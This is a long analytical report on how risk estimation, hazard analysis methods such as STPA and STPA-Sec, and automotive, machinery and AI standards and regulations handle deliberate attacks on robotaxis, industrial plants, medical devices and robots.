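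They argued that avoiding numbers also causes problems. In 1951, US intelligence officials wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". One of them, Sherman Kent, meant odds of 65 to 35 in favour, but the State Department took the phrase to mean much lower odds. When Kent asked his co-authors what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

Brown and Cox replied in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that analysts cannot base an estimate on information that only the attacker has. This is a good reason to distrust a precise figure, but a company still has to decide how much to spend on preventing attacks. If it spends nothing, it is acting as if attacks were too rare to matter, whether or not it writes down a probability.

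Attackers may be rare. *Terrorist Attacks and Comparable Risks, Part 1* (Schneier on Security, 2010) quotes a passage saying that Americans were nearly a thousand times more likely to die in an accident than to be killed by a terrorist, and concluding that terrorism outside war zones does too little damage to justify substantially higher spending. The comparison is old and does not concern attacks on machines, and existing security may also have kept deaths from terrorism low. But it gives reason to worry that a company that plans only for the worst attack will neglect accidents that hurt more people.

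The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) considered threat, vulnerability and consequence a suitable way to break risk into parts but warned, citing Cox, that mistakes in using such tools can invalidate the results. Dividing risk this way helps an engineer see what information is missing. Most problems arise when someone multiplies average values for the three parts and treats the product as a forecast.

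### Harm per attempt and the attacker's effort

An engineer can often study what would happen in an attack without knowing how likely the attack is. Conditional risk is the expected harm given an attempt:

conditional risk = probability of harm given an attempt × severity of that harm

The probability should be the chance that an attempt succeeds at a moment the attacker would choose. For RoboTack's crashes, that is 52.6 per cent, not 5.1 per cent.

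Conditional risk can then show how common attacks would have to be to justify a defence. Suppose a robotaxi company can afford one of two improvements. Better brakes would prevent three accidental injuries a year. A new response to blocked cars would prevent ten injuries in each serious attack. If r is the number of serious attacks a year, the new response prevents more injuries when:

10 × r > 3, or r > 0.3

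The company only needs to judge whether to expect more than about one serious attack every three years, not estimate an exact probability. Gilmer and colleagues reasoned similarly when they compared a hardened model's losses on ordinary inputs with its gains under attack.

Estimates of attacker effort can inform that judgement. They should cover the equipment, knowledge, access and time an attacker needs, and whether he can repeat the attack without getting caught. PlanFuzz's attacker needs boxes or bicycles, while Longo and colleagues assumed a budget of about 10,000 dollars for their attack on aircraft collision warnings. If both attacks had the same conditional risk, PlanFuzz's would deserve attention first. But effort alone cannot determine which attack to address first, because a false collision warning could endanger far more people than a stranded car.

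Bloomfield and colleagues recommend ranking attack scenarios by both the capabilities they require and their possible consequences. *Towards a Theory of Quantitative Vulnerability Analysis for Engineering Systems* (2026) proposes a more formal version, which measures how possible each state of a system is instead of how probable. If L(s) is the likelihood score for state s, its possibility is:

π(s) = L(s) / (the highest score of any state)

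The most plausible state gets a value of 1, and the others get fractions. Unlike probabilities, these values do not have to add up to 1, so "no attack" can have the value 1 without making the attacks seem negligible. The values help compare attacks, but they cannot show whether a defence is worth more than better brakes, because that depends on how often attacks happen.

*Insider threat modeling* (2019) describes a compromise called adversarial risk analysis. The defender works out the attacker's best choice, as in a security game, but assigns probabilities to what the attacker might want and believe. Standard game theory assumes that both sides share much of this knowledge. The compromise suits an engineer who has a rough idea of who might attack and why, but the quality of the answer depends on how accurate that idea is.

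### What incident records would have to contain

Better records could replace some of these guesses. Two reported attacks on Waymo passengers in 2026 show that such attacks happen, but to calculate a rate, an analyst would also need the number of journeys and an estimate of how many attacks went unreported. Calculating the harm per attempt would also require records of failed attempts.

Each record should include the software version, the machine's state at the time, which barriers were working and how sure the investigators are that someone acted on purpose. The collision warnings near Washington in March 2025 could count as an attack or as an accident with anti-drone equipment, and an attack rate based on so few cases would depend heavily on how the warnings were classified.

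Records of past attacks can also mislead if they don't account for the attackers' skill. In an invented example from Brown and Cox, skilled attackers succeeded in 50 per cent of their type A attacks and 91 per cent of their type B attacks, while the rates for unskilled attackers were 5 and 10 per cent. B was easier for both groups, but its overall success rate was only 11 per cent, compared with 46 per cent for A, because unskilled attackers had made nearly all the B attacks. A defender who saw only the overall rates would naturally strengthen its protection against A. Skilled attackers might then switch to B and succeed more often than before.

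Even complete records of past attacks can quickly go out of date. If attacks happened randomly at a stable rate, ten years without one would indicate, with 95 per cent confidence, a rate below about 0.3 a year. That is the threshold in the robotaxi example, so the company could reasonably argue for buying the brakes. But if someone then published a cheap and reliable way to trap the cars, the ten-year record would be little help in predicting attacks in the eleventh year.

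## How must hazard analysis change to include an attacker?

A robotaxi company has to identify possible attacks before it can compare their risks. Engineers can do this in a hazard analysis, a systematic search for ways a machine could hurt people. They developed most of the common methods to find possible causes of accidents, and some of these methods are much better than others at identifying deliberate attacks.

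### What the older methods ask

A fault tree starts with an unwanted event and works backwards to the combinations of causes that could produce it. In the chemical tank example, a spill requires the pump to run too long and both the shut-off and the overflow pipe to fail. An event tree works forwards from an initiating event and branches on whether each barrier works. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) lists how each part of a machine could fail and what would follow. Security engineers use attack trees, which put the attacker's goal at the top and the ways of reaching it underneath.

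| Method | Starting point | Questions about the taxi blocked in San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| Fault tree | An injured passenger | Which events together could lead to the injury? |
| Event tree | A violent man at the window | Does the car leave? Does the glass hold? Do the police arrive in time? |
| FMEA | Each part of the car | What if the brakes do not release, or a camera misses someone? |
| Attack tree | The goal of hurting a passenger | How could someone stop the car and reach the people inside? |

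FMEA is the least suitable method here, because every part of the taxi seems to have worked. It might even hide the problem, since analysts who ask what happens when a camera fails may write "the car stops" and count that as a safe result. The other three methods can all represent the attack. For example, analysts can put "the car correctly waits for a pedestrian" into a fault tree, but they have to think of it themselves, because questions about failures don't prompt it.

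Leveson traces the habit to a very old way of handling complexity, breaking a system into parts and examining each part alone. Some security methods still do this. Failure modes, vulnerabilities and effects analysis adds security weaknesses to the ways a part can go wrong, and *An STPA-based Approach for Systematic Security Analysis of In-vehicle Diagnostic and Software* (2020) classes it as component-based. Analysts could use it to record a weak password in a car's communications unit, but waiting for people is not a weakness of any one unit.

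### STPA and STPA-Sec

STPA treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, which can be a computer, a person or an organisation, gives commands to a process and receives information about it. People get hurt when the commands do not keep the process within safe limits. *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) describes STPA as similar to fault tree analysis but covering a broader set of scenarios, including some in which nothing fails.

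Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, explain its four steps:

1. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They turn each hazard into a constraint, a condition that the system must satisfy.
2. They draw the control structure, a diagram of who commands what and what information comes back.
3. They take each command in turn and ask when it would be unsafe.
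4. They look for scenarios that would explain an unsafe command, such as a sensor that reports late.

The third step comes with a checklist, which *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) quotes from Leveson's handbook. A controller can create a hazard by not giving a command, by giving it, by giving it too early, too late or out of order, or by continuing it too long or stopping it too soon.

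Young and Leveson (2013), in *Systems thinking for safety and security*, extended the method to deliberate harm and called the result STPA-Sec. The early steps stay the same, and analysts add intentional causes when they look for scenarios. Young and Leveson wanted security teams to focus less on threats and more on the vulnerable states that threats exploit. For example, a robotaxi company can list the states in which its passengers would be in danger, even though it cannot control who might attack them. A safeguard against one of those states may work against attackers nobody has thought of.

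*SAFE and Secure* describes a related method that separates an error's immediate effect on a component from the error's cause. For example, a late message has the same effect whether congestion or a jammer delayed it, so analysts can work out the consequences once for both causes.

### The blocked robotaxi, step by step

The following analysis is an illustration based on Griffith's account of the January 2026 attack. It is not Waymo's own analysis.

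The loss is an injured passenger, and the hazard is a car that stays still beside an assailant. This gives the constraint that the car must not stay beside someone who is attacking its passengers. The analysis must also include a competing loss, an injured pedestrian, for which the hazard is a car that moves towards someone too close for it to stop.

The control structure includes more than the car. The driving software commands the motor and brakes, and its sensors report where people are. The passengers can call Waymo's support line and the police. Their report reached Waymo's support staff, a controller that had no permitted command for that situation. A diagram of the car alone would omit this and suggest that the car lacked a way to detect hostility.

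Applying the checklist to the command "hold still" gives the following results:

| How the command is unsafe | Danger to passengers | Danger to people outside |
|---|---|---|
| The software does not give it | The car pulls out in front of a lorry | The car moves while someone is in its path |
| The software gives it | The car stops for an assailant although it has a clear way out | The car blocks an ambulance |
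| It comes too early or too late | The car stops before it has passed an approaching assailant | The car brakes too late for a pedestrian |
| It lasts too long or ends too soon | The car holds still throughout an attack | The car sets off before someone has moved clear |

The San Francisco attack belongs in the bottom row. The last step is to identify why the stop might continue too long. A passer-by might be reading his phone in front of the car, the software might mistake a poster for a person, or an attacker might deliberately stay within the car's stopping distance. The unsafe command is the same in each case, which supports the approach in *SAFE and Secure*, but the requirements differ. The passer-by will probably move when he looks up, so the car can wait for him. An attacker stays because he wants the car to wait, so the company needs a response that does not depend on his leaving.

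Each requirement also gives attackers something new to exploit:

| Possible requirement | How someone might exploit or defeat it |
|---|---|
| Passengers can report an attack | A passenger makes a false report |
| Support staff can direct the car away | Someone impersonates a passenger |
| The car leaves within a set time if it has a clear path | Attackers block the other paths and choose where it goes |
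| The car never moves towards a person within its stopping distance | The attacker stays within that distance |

Suppose, for illustration, that the car reacts in half a second and brakes at 4 m/s². At 5 km/h, it travels 0.7 metres before braking and 0.24 metres while braking, so it needs almost a metre of clear road to stop. But 5 km/h is walking pace, so the attacker can keep up. At 15 km/h, the car would outpace a walking attacker, but it would need just over 4 metres to stop.

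The car may be able to satisfy both constraints by reversing away if the road behind is empty, but it cannot if people are standing on every side. STPA reveals this conflict before anyone builds the car, but it has no rule for deciding whether the passengers or the people outside should bear the risk.

### When the safety procedure lets the attacker in

The safety response in the taxi case was a single command, but in a chemical plant it can be a long procedure, and one of the steps may give an attacker a new opening. *Safety Graph* (Podder, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to search for such openings automatically.

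They combine three models. An attack graph contains the steps an attacker can take through the computer network, a fault tree contains the ways in which faults in the plant lead to worse ones, and event trees contain the operators' procedures. All three use the same list of true-or-false facts, such as "the workstation is connected". Let s be the set of facts that are true now. A step a is possible only if s contains every fact the step requires, and it produces a new set:

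s′ = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a)

Here del(a) is the set of facts that the step makes false, and add(a) is the set it makes true. The operators' procedure can therefore create a fact that makes an attack possible. A program called a planner then searches for a sequence of steps that leads from a starting state to a disaster.

Podder and colleagues tried this on a simulation of the Tennessee Eastman plant, which chemical engineers commonly use to test control systems. The attacker started with access to the office network, perhaps gained by phishing. Given only the attack graph and the fault tree, the planner found a way to lower the reactor's pressure but no way to rupture the reactor.

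The researchers found a route to rupture when they added the operators' procedures to the analysis. To the operators, the attack looked like a failed pressure sensor. Their procedure told them to check the controller's program from an engineering workstation, which until then had been off the network. Once they connected it, the attacker could reach it and load a program with a false pressure setting. The operators might then think the plant had recovered, while further faults, including a failure of the technical protection, led to the rupture.

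Skipping the check would keep the attacker from reaching the workstation, but the operators would lose a chance to discover tampering with the controller. Podder and colleagues recommend isolating the workstation during the check, and they confirmed that the planner's original route then failed.

The comparison between the models with and without procedures is weaker than it looks, because the printed code allows a rupture only after the operators' procedure has finished, whatever its outcome. Rupture is therefore impossible by definition in the model without procedures. The case in which operators skip only the workstation check is better evidence, because the rest of the procedure still runs.

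The researchers also carried out the planner's steps on virtual machines connected to the simulated plant, and the plant's pressure rose past the limit. The computer attacks therefore worked on that equipment, but a real plant may not have the same weakness. The model assumes that the attacker uses only known software vulnerabilities, operators' procedures have fixed and documented outcomes, and nobody changes the network during the analysis. The operators behaved correctly, but the attacker also altered the controller's program, so the attack was partly a conventional break-in.

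The planner took 0.8 seconds on a model with 32 faults and about 190 barriers. In larger tests, doubling the route's length made the search take about eight times as long. Podder and colleagues prove that a route exists in the planner's version exactly when it exists in their graph. The proof does not guarantee the same for the plant itself, because the planner could use the workstation only after someone had recorded that the check would connect it.

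### False data in medical devices

If someone alters a glucose reading on its way to an app that recommends insulin, the app may recommend the correct dose for a blood sugar level the patient does not have. *SAMD* (Hallajiyan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that looks for such attacks in devices that use machine learning. The tool automates part of STPA-Sec because manufacturers know what their devices are for but often lack the security expertise to identify deliberate causes of harm.

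*Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2025), from largely the same research group, suggests that manufacturers need the help. The group examined summaries that manufacturers had submitted to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). For more than 65 per cent of the devices, the manufacturer either gave no information about how it had assessed security or used a method that the researchers considered inadequate. In earlier manual work, the group had judged 11 of 15 devices susceptible to false data.

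An analyst gives SAMD a diagram showing the device and everything that sends data to it. The tool finds the device's technologies, such as Bluetooth, in its documentation and looks up the ten most recent vulnerabilities for each in a public database. A large language model then flags those that would let someone insert or alter data, and writes a scenario for each, from the attacker's first reconnaissance to the effect on the patient.

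Hallajiyan and colleagues tested the tool on five FDA-cleared devices, including an insulin-dosing app and software that examines retinal images for diabetic eye disease. The tool retrieved 165 vulnerabilities and selected 57 as relevant, but human reviewers confirmed only 36 of those. They also checked 22 of the 108 vulnerabilities the tool had rejected and found no relevant ones. Because the sample was small, the tool could still have missed up to about a dozen relevant vulnerabilities.

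Hallajiyan and colleagues checked the scenarios less thoroughly than the vulnerabilities. People reviewed five scenarios, one per device, to choose among three language models, and picked GPT-4o. Two other models then judged all 36 of its scenarios, and a scenario passed only if both approved every step. The researchers report 95.3 per cent accuracy, which is the unweighted average of the five devices' scores. The retinal software, which accounted for 17 of the 36 scenarios, scored 76.5 per cent, and the other four devices scored 100 per cent. Counting each scenario equally, 32 of 36 passed, or 89 per cent. Nobody carried out the attacks, and the researchers recommend that a person review the results.

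SAMD can help with false inputs that exploit published software vulnerabilities. It would not find an attack like the one on the taxi, because a vulnerability database has no entry for a man standing in front of a car. Its language model is also instructed to discard vulnerabilities that only interrupt service, though a patient may also be in danger if the readings stop.

### Components that learn

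STPA has an advantage when a machine contains a neural network, because analysts can often identify an unsafe command without knowing how the network produced it. For instance, they can see that braking hard on a clear motorway is dangerous, although explaining why the network might give that command is much harder.

*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with learned components, only five of which dealt with security. The survey found two gaps. Most papers considered only the system in operation, and the survey's table lists only two that also modelled development, although the system's mistakes might originate in the training data or the training process. All the papers treated the learned model as a single box, so they could not trace a mistake to a particular layer of the network.

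Qi and colleagues propose DeepSTPA, which adds data collection, training and the network's layers to the control structure. They applied it to an automatic emergency braking system, and their diagram contained more detail than the diagram from an earlier STPA. That is only indirect evidence that the method prevents more accidents, and analysts would have more commands to examine. The extra detail might help explain why TrashFuzz's bins made a car treat a red light as green, but it would have added little in San Francisco, where perception was correct.

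### Do these methods find attacks that others miss?

There is little evidence that methods that focus more on the attacker produce better hazard analyses. *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (2020) describes a study in which Wei and Madnick used STPA-Sec and another method, CHASSIS, to analyse wireless software updates for cars. CHASSIS pays more attention to what a misuser might do, but STPA-Sec identified more hazards. CHASSIS was better suited to analysing the life cycle of information. The study covered only one case, and identifying more hazards does not necessarily make an analysis more useful.

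The same paper reports that Schmittner, Ma and Puschner found that STPA-Sec gave little guidance on intentional causes, its main addition to STPA. They also found that it neglected confidentiality and any exchange of data not directly connected to controlling the process. Confidentiality can matter for physical safety, because an attacker who wanted to make the hospital robot hit someone by requesting a glass of water would have to know how its makers had set its safety filter.

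Researchers found several of the attacks on correct behaviour by searching simulations, not by hazard analysis, as with PlanFuzz, *D4+* and the attack on the hospital robot. An STPA of the robot might have listed "the arm approaches an obstacle too fast to stop", but it would probably not have revealed which errand leads to that state. A search program can test thousands of errands, but someone must first specify which outcomes count as harm, and hazard analysis is a good way to identify them.

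It is also unclear whether different analysts would reach the same results. Researchers could test this by giving several teams the same machine and comparing their lists, but the evaluations of Safety Graph and SAMD did not. Human reviewers disagreed with SAMD's language model about 21 of the 57 vulnerabilities it had selected, which is some reason to expect analysts to disagree too. The number of hazards also depends on how finely analysts divide them. Hong and colleagues used a language model to analyse an app that recommends hiking trails. The model listed 1,159 hazards, which they reduced to 50 by merging similar ones.

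### When can an analysis stop?

Generating those hazards took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars. Judging them takes longer, and Hong and colleagues explored safeguards for only three. Analysts therefore need a way to decide when to stop that doesn't depend on running out of ideas.

*SaSeVAL* (Wolschke, Sangchoolie and colleagues, 2021) describes a method for analysing attacks on vehicle safety. Analysts combine each safety goal with each type of attack, such as forged messages or jamming, and describe any way the attack could violate the goal. They then check these descriptions against a library of known threats. For each threat not covered, they should either write a new description or justify leaving the threat out.

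The researchers tried this on an automated car that must return control to its driver when it receives a roadworks warning, and produced 23 attack descriptions. In one, someone replays a warning from another place or vehicle, which encryption and authentication alone would not stop. For a car that its owner unlocks by phone, they found 27 attacks that could affect safety and two that concerned privacy.

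Wolschke and colleagues say that their method ensures complete security testing, but the testing can be complete only for the goals and threats that the analysts have listed. The library sorts threats into the six categories of Microsoft's STRIDE model: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. A man standing in front of a taxi fits these categories poorly, and is at best an unusual case of denial of service. The method also uses accident analysis to rate how often people encounter a dangerous situation. In the roadworks example, the rating refers to road statistics, which don't account for an attacker who goes to roadworks deliberately.

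For attacks on correct behaviour, analysts can reasonably stop once they have examined every command in all four ways and recorded an accidental cause, a deliberate cause and a requirement for each unsafe command, or a reason for omitting any of these. They would have to resume when a requirement adds a new command or someone publishes a new kind of attack. This rule makes gaps easier for a reviewer to spot, but it cannot prove that none remain.

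### One team or two?

Young and Leveson favour a team that combines knowledge of security, operations and the particular system, because it can notice early when two requirements conflict. If safety engineers write "hold still near people" while security engineers look only for break-ins, nobody may ask what happens when a person uses the rule against the passengers. Podder and colleagues blame a similar division in industry, where one team looks after office computers and another looks after plant controls.

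Separate teams have advantages too. Finding a flaw in a Bluetooth connection takes different training from judging how a reactor responds to falling pressure. A security team also has to protect patient records and other information whose theft may never cause physical harm, so an analysis limited to injuries would leave out part of the team's job.

In the process that Wolschke and colleagues describe, security and safety experts work separately and then compare results. Security experts collect the harmful outcomes that seem relevant to safety, and safety experts check these against their own list of hazardous events. Where the lists overlap, the safety experts can refine the security scenarios with their knowledge of driving situations. If an outcome appears only on the security list, the process treats it as purely a security matter, because its cause is an attack rather than a fault.

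That last rule would be a mistake for the blocked taxi. The attack is missing from a list of faults because nothing failed, and it would also be missing from the security list if the security experts considered only computer attacks. But the remedy may involve changing how the car behaves around pedestrians, which is the safety team's responsibility. The evaluations of SaSeVAL and Safety Graph did not compare joint teams with separate ones, so the choice depends more on these arguments than on data. Specialists could work separately on causes, as long as they start from the same list of losses and hazards and review every unsafe command together.

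## Do safety and security standards cover these attacks?

Safety and security teams at car companies use separate standards. A standard records what experts agree is good practice, and following it is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. If neither team's standards cover an attack, a company could follow them all and never examine that attack.

Three attacks show the limits of what the standards cover. In the first, someone doctors a road sign so that a car misreads it. In the second, a man stands in front of a taxi to attack its passengers. In the third, a hospital visitor asks a robot to run a permitted errand that causes its next task to end in a collision. Bao and colleagues call this third attack goal insertion.

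### How the car standards divide the work

Engineers use ISO 26262 for functional safety, the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems. They identify the hazards a malfunction could cause, set safety goals and control the faults that could violate those goals.

ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which means the absence of unreasonable risk from gaps in a system's specification or performance when nothing has malfunctioned. For example, a camera may be unable to read signs against a low sun. The low sun is then a triggering condition, a circumstance in the surroundings that turns such a gap into hazardous behaviour.

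ISO/SAE 21434 is a cybersecurity standard for vehicles. Engineers following it list the parts and functions that need protection, then work out how an attacker could compromise them, how hard that would be and who would suffer.

The introduction to ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), the current edition of ISO 21448, assigns the causes of hazardous events to different standards. These are the entries that matter most here:

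| Cause of the hazardous event | Standard |
|---|---|
| Faults in electrical or electronic systems | ISO 26262 |
| Functional insufficiencies, including those of AI algorithms | ISO 21448 |
| Reasonably foreseeable misuse by the user or other road participants | ISO 21448 and ISO 26262 |
| Attacks that exploit vehicle security vulnerabilities | ISO/SAE 21434 |
| Effects of the surroundings, such as other road users or weather | ISO 21448, ISO 26262 and others |

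The doctored sign fits two of these rows. If dirt or peeling paint made a car misread a sign, a SOTIF engineer would have to consider it under ISO 21448. That standard does not apply to cybersecurity threats, so it would not cover the same pattern painted by someone to deceive the car. The security team should then take over, but ISO/SAE 21434 describes a process and does not list specific attacks on sensors. A team that thinks mainly about passwords and network messages could follow that process without considering painted signs.

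Even so, the standards cover the doctored sign better than the other two attacks. Making perception software produce a wrong output is a familiar kind of security problem. The software's tendency to misread certain patterns is also a functional insufficiency, regardless of who painted the sign.

### Is blocking a car "feature abuse"?

The blocked taxi is harder to classify because, on a strict reading, none of the three standards covers the attack. ISO 26262 does not apply because nothing malfunctioned. ISO 21448 excludes "deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use", which ISO calls feature abuse, and the man acted deliberately. He also did not tamper with the car's software or data, so a security engineer might see no vulnerability.

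The exclusion clearly covers a driver who hangs a weight on the steering wheel so that the car detects hands on it. It less clearly covers a pedestrian, who is not using the car and so may not be able to violate its intended use. The table supports a broader reading, because it assigns foreseeable misuse by other road participants to ISO 21448. Two attacks on Waymo passengers were reported in 2026, so a robotaxi company would now struggle to argue that such behaviour is unforeseeable.

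Changes in the wording support both sides. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019) defined feature abuse as "intentional alteration to the system operation". It defined misuse as using the system in a way the manufacturer did not intend, excluding only deliberate alterations to the system. The man in San Francisco altered nothing, so that exclusion probably would not have applied to him. The current edition, from 2022, extended the exclusion to deliberate actions more generally, but it also added other road participants to the table. A note in its introduction still excludes only intentional alterations from foreseeable misuse.

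Other parts of the 2022 edition also give reasons to examine the attack. Remote assistance is in scope if it can affect the vehicle's decisions and lead to a hazard, so an engineer would have reason to ask why Waymo's support staff could not direct the car away, even if the attacker were out of scope. ISO also added a clause on monitoring cars after release, which gives a company a process for reviewing incidents like this one.

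A security engineer could also identify the same attack using ISO/SAE 21434. The standard defines a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit as part of an attack, and a missing requirement can be a weakness. The lack of a rule for getting a car away from an assailant seems to meet this definition. However, the standard defines threats in terms of damage to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of something worth protecting. The engineer would have to treat the attack as a loss of availability, although it only resembles one.

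The misuse reading is the stronger of the two broad readings because the table names other road participants directly. But the text is ambiguous enough that a company could believe the attack was out of scope, leave it out, and still claim to comply. Under the 2019 edition, a company could claim compliance by listing the standard's objectives and arguing that it had met them.

### Newer guidance for automated driving

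Three newer documents, all voluntary, partly close the gap. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends the existing safety standards to AI components and the errors in their outputs. It helps with the doctored sign, which the car misreads, but adds little for the blocked taxi, which perceived its surroundings correctly.

ISO/TS 5083, published in 2025, gives guidance on designing and testing self-driving cars. It includes cybersecurity considerations alongside safety, so the safety and security teams have more opportunity to notice an attack that each had left to the other.

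UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, instead requires the developer to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the product is acceptably safe. The argument must cover the whole product, whatever the cause of harm, so the developer can't leave out the blocked taxi just because nothing malfunctioned. The standard covers security in less detail. It requires a security plan but leaves most of the plan's content to other standards. An independent assessor might notice that the safety case doesn't mention people who block the car, but only if the assessor thinks of them.

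### What the law requires of driverless cars

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets binding conditions for the official approval that a fully automated vehicle needs in the European Union. The manufacturer has to show that it gave acceptable consideration to "operational safety", which includes the risk from reasonably foreseeable misuse or errors by occupants and other road users. This definition has no exception for deliberate actions, unlike the one in ISO 21448.

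This is the best legal argument that a manufacturer must analyse the blocked taxi. A manufacturer could reply that "misuse" does not naturally describe a violent crime. The regulation's examples of pedestrian behaviour also include only crossing the road and walking beside it. But manufacturers must also cover other reasonably foreseeable critical situations, so the examples alone do not exclude the blocked taxi.

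Several of the regulation's other conditions would affect how a taxi could respond:

- If the manufacturer's safety plan relies on a remote operator, passengers must be able to call the operator through an audiovisual link. The operator must have a view of the inside of the car and its surroundings.
- Passengers must have a way to get out of a stationary vehicle, which helps little if the attacker is at the door.
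- After the car has stopped to reduce risk, a remote operator may ask it to move to a better place nearby at up to 6 km/h, a brisk walking pace, if this is safe. The software still does the driving.
- Protecting people inside the vehicle must not take priority over protecting people outside it.

The last condition would make it hard to justify a car pushing through people to save its passengers. The law therefore gives manufacturers a reason to analyse the attack but restricts what they can do about it.

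The regulation's test for unreasonable risk is more favourable to manufacturers. Risk is unreasonable if it is higher overall than for a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. A robotaxi company could therefore argue that having fewer crashes makes up for leaving passengers easier to trap. The European Commission suggests a possible target of one death per ten million hours of operation, based on accident data for buses, coaches, lorries and cars. These data do not measure how often people would attack a car because it is driverless.

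UN Regulation No. 155, which covers security, requires the manufacturer to protect the driving system from unauthorised access. This would apply to someone who broke into the car's software, but not to the man at the bumper, because he didn't access the system.

The EU rules initially limited each vehicle type to 1,500 registrations a year, according to Europalov, a Norwegian site on European law. Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026) explains that an amendment removed the limit in March 2026 for cars that park themselves in suitable car parks. The amendment did not remove the limit for robotaxis.

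In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The two regulations fall under separate treaties, and neither bound manufacturers by itself in late 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified countries of one of them, Regulation No. 185, on 30 July. It counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object within six months, so it cannot take effect before the end of January 2027.

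The second is Global Technical Regulation No. 26, which falls under a treaty that includes the United States. Each signatory is expected to start putting some or all of it into national law. A country that decides it cannot do so must explain why in writing, according to *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) from NHTSA, the US vehicle safety agency.

Both regulations rely more on safety cases, monitoring after release and the manufacturer's safety management than on fixed tests, as Japan's representative explained at a UN session recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Whether manufacturers analyse the blocked taxi scenario could therefore depend heavily on what the authorities expect a safety case to contain.

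UN working groups are still writing guidance on this, which they hope will be adopted in March 2027. GlobalAutoRegs' (2026) summaries of their papers show that some relevant questions remain open. One British paper suggests new requirements for what a car should do when remote support does not arrive as expected. Another group postponed its work on cars that stop where they contribute to a collision. An attacker using PlanFuzz's roadside boxes might want to make a car stop in such a place. The deadline for draft amendments is January 2029.

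None of the European conditions applied to the taxi in San Francisco. NHTSA is updating its guidance on automated driving, but that guidance is voluntary. The proposed chapters cover remote assistance and encounters with emergency crews, but none is specifically about attacks on passengers.

### Robots and industrial plants

ISO 10218 is the main safety standard for industrial robots. Its 2025 revision added cybersecurity requirements for cases where a breach could affect safety. A hospital delivery robot is not an industrial robot, so its designers would have to look to other standards, such as ISO 13482 for personal care robots.

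The visitor's request for a glass of water raises a different problem from the blocked taxi. He uses the robot for its intended purpose, so his request does not look like misuse or a security breach. Any machine safety standard requires designers to assess the risks of intended use, but they would find this attack only if they tested the errand and the delivery in sequence.

Chemical plants commonly follow IEC 61511, which covers automatic protection such as the shut-off on a tank. The standard includes a security risk assessment that considers attacks on the protective system's hardware and software. Engineers who carry it out should find a weakness that lets someone disable the shut-off remotely. They could still miss a contractor who waits to act until the shut-off is out for repair, because he doesn't attack the system's hardware or software.

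The EU's Machinery Regulation, a binding law due to apply from 20 January 2027, has the broadest wording. Where the circumstances and risks make it appropriate, a machine's control system must withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that lead to a hazardous situation. This applies whether or not the attacker broke into the software. A visitor who requested water to cause a collision would seem to qualify, although a manufacturer might argue that a permitted user is not a third party. Before Bao and colleagues published their attack, the manufacturer might also have argued that it was unforeseeable. The regulation does not protect the taxi's passengers, because ordinary road vehicles have their own approval laws.

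Article 15 of the EU AI Act is more specific about the method of attack. High-risk AI systems must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. The article mentions inputs designed to make a model err, a description that closely fits a doctored sign. Article 15 does not apply directly to cars, but the Act requires EU lawmakers to take the article's requirements into account when they write new vehicle rules.

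For a robot whose AI counts as high-risk, the word "unauthorised" in Article 15 is a problem because the hospital allows visitors to make requests. Another part of the article may fit better, since it requires resilience to errors, faults or inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, including those that arise from interaction with people. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate.

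### Treating an attack as a triggering condition

Letting engineers count attacks as triggering conditions in the existing SOTIF process could close the gap between the car standards. They could then analyse the car's response without first deciding whether the cause is a safety or security problem, as with the method in *SAFE and Secure*.

Shimizu, Suzuki and colleagues (2021) argued that neither the 2019 edition of ISO 21448 nor ISO/SAE 21434 dealt with the safety of a car whose sensors were under attack. They built a framework for evaluating how such attacks limit performance, described in *Evaluation Framework for Performance Limitation of Autonomous Systems under Sensor Attack*.

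They used STPA to apply the framework to a car with automatic emergency braking. They wrote five safety constraints, including that the car must brake in time when an object ahead is too close. They then identified 21 unsafe control actions and 15 scenarios that could lead to them. Matching these scenarios with 11 types of sensor attack from earlier research, such as jamming a radar or blinding a LiDAR, produced 102 attack scenarios.

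In a simulation, a pedestrian stepped out from behind parked vehicles in front of a car travelling at 25 km/h while an attacker jammed the car's radar. When the car used radar alone, it crashed more often if the jamming signal was stronger or the attacker was closer. In one test, the car hit the pedestrian when it used radar alone but stopped in time when it also used a camera.

Shimizu and colleagues also varied how much evidence the car needed before it accepted that an object was real. The car crashed less often when it required two detections in a row than when it required nine out of 12, because it reacted sooner. The faster setting sometimes made it brake too early, which they treated as a comfort issue. An attacker who wants to cause a needless stop may be able to exploit that setting, because he would have to fake only two detections.

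The experiments were all simulations and covered only a few of the 102 scenarios. The list of attacks came from research on deceiving or disabling sensors, so it would not include a man who stands in front of a car. But the method does not depend on that list. Engineers could add real objects and people that an attacker might arrange, and compare them with the same unsafe control actions.

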